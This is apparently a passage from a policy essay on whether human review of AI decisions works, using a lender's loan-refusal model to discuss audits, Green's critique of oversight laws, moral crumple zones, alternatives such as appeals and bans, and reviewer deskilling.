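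The Dutch study found similar uncertainty about the selection tools. Several public bodies wanted a common view of how effective a tool should be. One wanted no more than 50% of its selections to prove justified, because it thought a higher figure would mean it was looking too narrowly at certain groups. Another organisation might consider 50% a failure.

Technical standards could eventually set test methods and perhaps minimum results. Until then, the auditor can reasonably compare a lender's normal performance with its performance under good conditions. If its officers catch 60% of planted mistakes when they have plenty of time, but 30% in a normal week, working conditions have probably halved the value of the review. The auditor can criticise that without knowing what catch rate the law requires.

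A legal threshold would work better if it limited the mistakes left after review. Suppose a regulator requires that no more than 5% of refusals be wrong when the letters go out. Officers would have to catch about half of the wrong refusals if 10% of the model's refusals were wrong, but only about a sixth if 6% were. A fixed catch rate would require the same share in both cases, even though applicants face different risks. The regulator would also need to limit wrong approvals, because otherwise a lender could pass by approving almost everyone.

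Lawmakers or regulators should set that limit openly for each type of decision, because the choice between 5% and 1% depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does and how much review society is willing to pay for. They should also specify whether an inconclusive test counts as a pass. A result of 22% to 40% clearly fails a pass mark of 50%, but is inconclusive for one of 35%. Requiring the whole interval to be above the mark would be fair to applicants, and a lender that just missed could plant more files to narrow the interval.

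Reviews need repeated testing because staff, workloads and models change. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuously assessing whether human control works, and the EDPS wants organisations to re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update the system. The EDPS checklist also includes independent audits that cover the people operating the system. An outside auditor should choose the planted files, since a lender that writes its own test can make sure its officers pass.

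## Whether to require a human reviewer at all

If an audit shows that reviewers miss most of an AI's mistakes, lawmakers can demand better review or ask whether the law should require human review at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the fullest case against relying on the requirement. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and similar texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green finds that, under all three approaches, people can't do the oversight the policies ask of them, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt bad systems.

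### Green's two objections

Experiments and field studies support much of the first objection, though "can't" is too strong. Hotline staff in Allegheny County often noticed families whose risk scores were too low. Green's explanation of the difficulty is more useful than the general claim. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which Green argues is harder than making their own.

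The second objection, that human review can lead organizations to accept flawed models, would matter even if reviewers were fairly good. Suppose the example lender's board learns that 10% of the model's refusals are wrong. Without reviewers, the board would have to fix the model or stop using it. If a manager can say that an officer checks every refusal, the board may approve the model as it is.

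Green sees this in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness, so it relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, all the court's doubts still apply.

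It is harder to show that officials would have rejected these tools without a human reviewer to point to. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. This shows that an organisation can use its staff as a defence, but not that the service would otherwise have dropped the algorithm. Green doesn't measure how often that would happen.

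### Blame without control

The reviewer can also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes several accidents in which this happened. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but within two weeks of the accident a newspaper headline blamed it mainly on "human error".

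In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian, and that Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. The driver may have been partly to blame, because she may have been looking at a phone, but she had not designed the software or disabled the automatic braking.

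A loan officer with 96 seconds per file could take the blame in the same way. Fear of blame can also discourage people from overruling the software, as an example from Crootof and colleagues shows. Many US states require doctors to consult a risk score before they prescribe opioids. The company behind the score insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing.

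Elish also describes a case where the blame went to the manufacturer instead. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. By the time the public heard about it, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. A lender may not want this kind of inquiry, but keeping records of workloads and screens makes one possible.

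Many rules don't specify what the human is for, which makes all these problems worse. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that software lacks something people have, such as judgement, and add a person to supply it without considering how the two will work together. The researchers suspect that many of these people are "stand-ins", there mainly to show that somebody has done something about automation.

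### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

The usual argument for human review, that people correct errors, weakens as the AI improves. Suppose the lender's officers catch half of the wrong refusals and overturn 2% of the right ones.

| | Current model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals before review, out of 3,000 | 300 | 30 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 150 | 15 |
| Wrong approvals added | 54 | 59 |
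| Total errors after review | 204 | 74 |

The officers are equally skilled in both columns, but their review removes about a third of the current model's errors and more than doubles the better model's. If *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of right refusals that officers overturn, review reduces total errors only when *e* is greater than *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*). Here that threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.52, or about 3.8%. A lawmaker who thinks a wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong approval might still want officers to review the better model's refusals, but that review would produce about four wrong approvals for each wrong refusal it corrects.

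Other arguments for a reviewer don't depend on the officer being more accurate. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Even a model that is right 99% of the time refuses an applicant because of how other people behaved. An officer can ask whether her two missed payments are good evidence about her, given that she was in hospital at the time.

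However, officers generalise too. An officer who approves this applicant probably believes that people who recover from an illness usually start paying again. Loan decisions are largely predictions, so individual justice adds less to them than to deciding whether a struggling borrower deserves a payment holiday. That decision also depends on what the lender owes the borrower, which cannot be determined from a repayment record.

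Even then, adding a human reviewer may not be enough. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that when people and machines decide together, attention can shift to the automated part and away from the moral questions. Binns also warns that applying human judgment unevenly creates its own inequities. If officers read only the 600 borderline files, the other 2,400 refused applicants get no individual justice. A lender that relies on the individual justice argument therefore has to review everyone or have a fair reason for choosing whom to review.

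Another argument for requiring a reviewer is that a person can answer questions and take responsibility, which software can't do however accurate it is. But at a lender, that person could be the head of credit, who doesn't have to review each file. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, which would also answer much of Elish's objection.

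Applicants may find a decision easier to accept if a person can explain it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But if a loan officer doesn't understand why the model refused a loan, the explanation is only a guess. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) notes that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. When the review doesn't work, that trust is misplaced and could harm them.

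Reviewers can also limit a mass error by being slow. Suppose a faulty update makes the lender's model refuse everyone, or about 476 applicants each working day. Four officers who each read 36 files a day can confirm only 144 of these refusals, so the queue grows by 332 files a day and somebody will soon ask why. This protection works even if the officers are no better than the model, because a model that is normally right 99% of the time can still fail everywhere at once. But it works only if the officers spend ten minutes on each file, since someone who clicks "confirm" every ten seconds would clear all 476 in about 80 minutes.

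However, employing a reviewer is an expensive way to slow down automated decisions. The lender could instead hold every refusal letter for a day and stop the system automatically if the share of applications refused jumped from 30% to 40%. This would catch the faulty update sooner than a growing queue would, though it might miss a fault that affected only a small group of applicants.

### What the alternatives fix and miss

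Lawmakers have several other ways to protect applicants, and can combine them with a human reviewer or use them instead.

| Alternative | What it fixes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before use that the oversight works | Reviews that could never have worked | Later changes, and aims that nobody can measure |
| Independent checks on the overseers | Weak reviewers, and organisations that assess themselves | People harmed before the next check |
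| Appeal to a human | Facts that the AI never had | People who don't appeal |
| Ban on some uses | Harms that remain when the AI is accurate | Any benefits of those uses |
| Accuracy and fairness standards | Errors across the whole system | People who want a hearing |

Green would require public bodies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would first ask how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, Green would let it decide mostly alone and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would have people decide without it. In between, Green would have people decide by default and use the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves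 their decisions.

The experiments would begin with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then move to the professionals who will use the system. The agency would keep monitoring afterwards. It would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval for surveillance technology under a 2018 ordinance. No elected body approves a private lender's systems, but a financial regulator could require the same tests.

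Laux supports testing but sees a limit to it. Most people agree that fewer deaths and injuries are better, so a safety test has a clear benchmark. People agree much less on what makes a decision fair. The lender can test whether its officers notice a misread payslip, but before it can test whether they protect applicants' rights, someone has to decide what that would mean in practice.

**Independent checks.** Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes fail, just as democracies assume that officials may abuse their power. Laux therefore proposes that institutions justify the overseers' role, rotate them, have groups make some decisions, limit each institution's powers, let people challenge the results, and be open about how the oversight works. Some of these principles conflict. An auditor who hopes for another contract may be too lenient with a lender, but one replaced every year would know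 less about its lending.

Laux points out that two reviewers are too few to pool their judgments, because neither can outvote the other. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will disagree in 32% of cases, while a majority of three will be right in about 90%. Having three people review every refusal would take the lender 1,500 hours a month, so triple review makes sense only for its most serious decisions.

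The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the EU AI Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments could shift regulatory power to private actors and weaken democratic oversight. If industry writes the standard and pays the assessor, the check is not independent of the lenders, even though it is independent of their loan officers.

Green objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't use it. Green also doubts that the human will decide better than the algorithm. The first objection is strong, but the second is weaker when the applicant brings new evidence on appeal. A model may predict better than any officer from the same file, but it can't take account of a hospital letter that wasn't in that file. Appeals therefore remain useful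 even when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer.

The law would have to specify what the appeal involves. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) observes that the idea of a right to a human decision is spreading, but that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. A useful definition could require the lender to recheck similar cases when an appeal reveals a fault, so that the appeal also helps people who never made one.

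**Bans.** Green argues that some uses of AI should be banned even with human oversight, such as police facial recognition and predictive policing. Several US jurisdictions had banned or paused such uses by 2021. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A more accurate system might have spared this man, but it would have made it easier to track everyone else. A ban based on objections to surveillance therefore stays justified as the technology improves, unlike one based on the system's errors.

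**Accuracy and fairness standards.** A regulator could limit the share of wrong refusals, overall and for each major group of applicants, and let the lender decide how to meet the limit. This suits cases where the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, because the lender could use the AI without also paying officers whose changes would make the results worse. The regulator would still need competent people to reread a sample of files.

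Standards alone would give nothing to a person who wants an explanation or a hearing. Crootof and colleagues suggest matching each measure to its purpose: audits to reduce errors, disclosure to provide reasons, and a right to contest decisions to protect dignity. For ordinary loans, strict standards and a good right of appeal would probably protect applicants better than compulsory human review if the model makes only 30 wrong refusals. The lender has a much weaker case for dropping the review with the current model, which makes 300.

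### AI agents and fading skills

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, make it harder for a person to check everything. Suppose the lender gives each of its 10,000 monthly applications to an agent that takes 40 steps to request documents, check them and recommend a decision. Reviewing all 400,000 steps for 15 seconds each would take about 1,667 hours a month, as long as it would take people to decide every application themselves at ten minutes each.

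Sometimes a person has no time to act. The Parliament Magazine reports that the Uber test car alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision, after driving itself for almost 20 minutes. A law could not rely on the driver to prevent the crash at that point. People can still set limits in advance, such as a maximum speed for self-driving.

Few decisions about people are too urgent to wait for a human reviewer. An AI agent may prepare a loan refusal in seconds, but the letter can wait until a loan officer has reviewed it. Where delay would do harm, as with a suspected fraudulent payment, the software could block the payment immediately and a person could decide within hours whether to close the account. Even a temporary block can harm people, as Uber's drivers found, so it needs a short time limit. The rule should therefore require human review before a decision has a lasting or serious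 effect on someone, rather than before each step.

An officer who reviews only the final decision can miss earlier mistakes, though, because the agent chooses which documents to request and what to put in the file. If it never asked about the two missed payments, the officer won't see the hospital letter and may find nothing wrong with the refusal. The officer needs to be able to contact the applicant, and someone should regularly check a sample of the agent's full logs.

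Reviewers may also lose the skills they need over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, but that AI now does the work that used to give them that practice. Elish describes a similar problem in aviation. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, two of its three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft, and some analysts think this lack of manual practice helps explain why the crew failed to recover from a stall.

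The lender could keep its officers in practice by having them decide 500 of the 10,000 monthly applications without AI, which would take about 83 hours. But if the model is wrong 1% of the time and the officers 4%, this would add about 15 wrong decisions a month and harm real applicants. Practising on old files would harm nobody, but it would not teach officers to question applicants to find out what is missing from their files.
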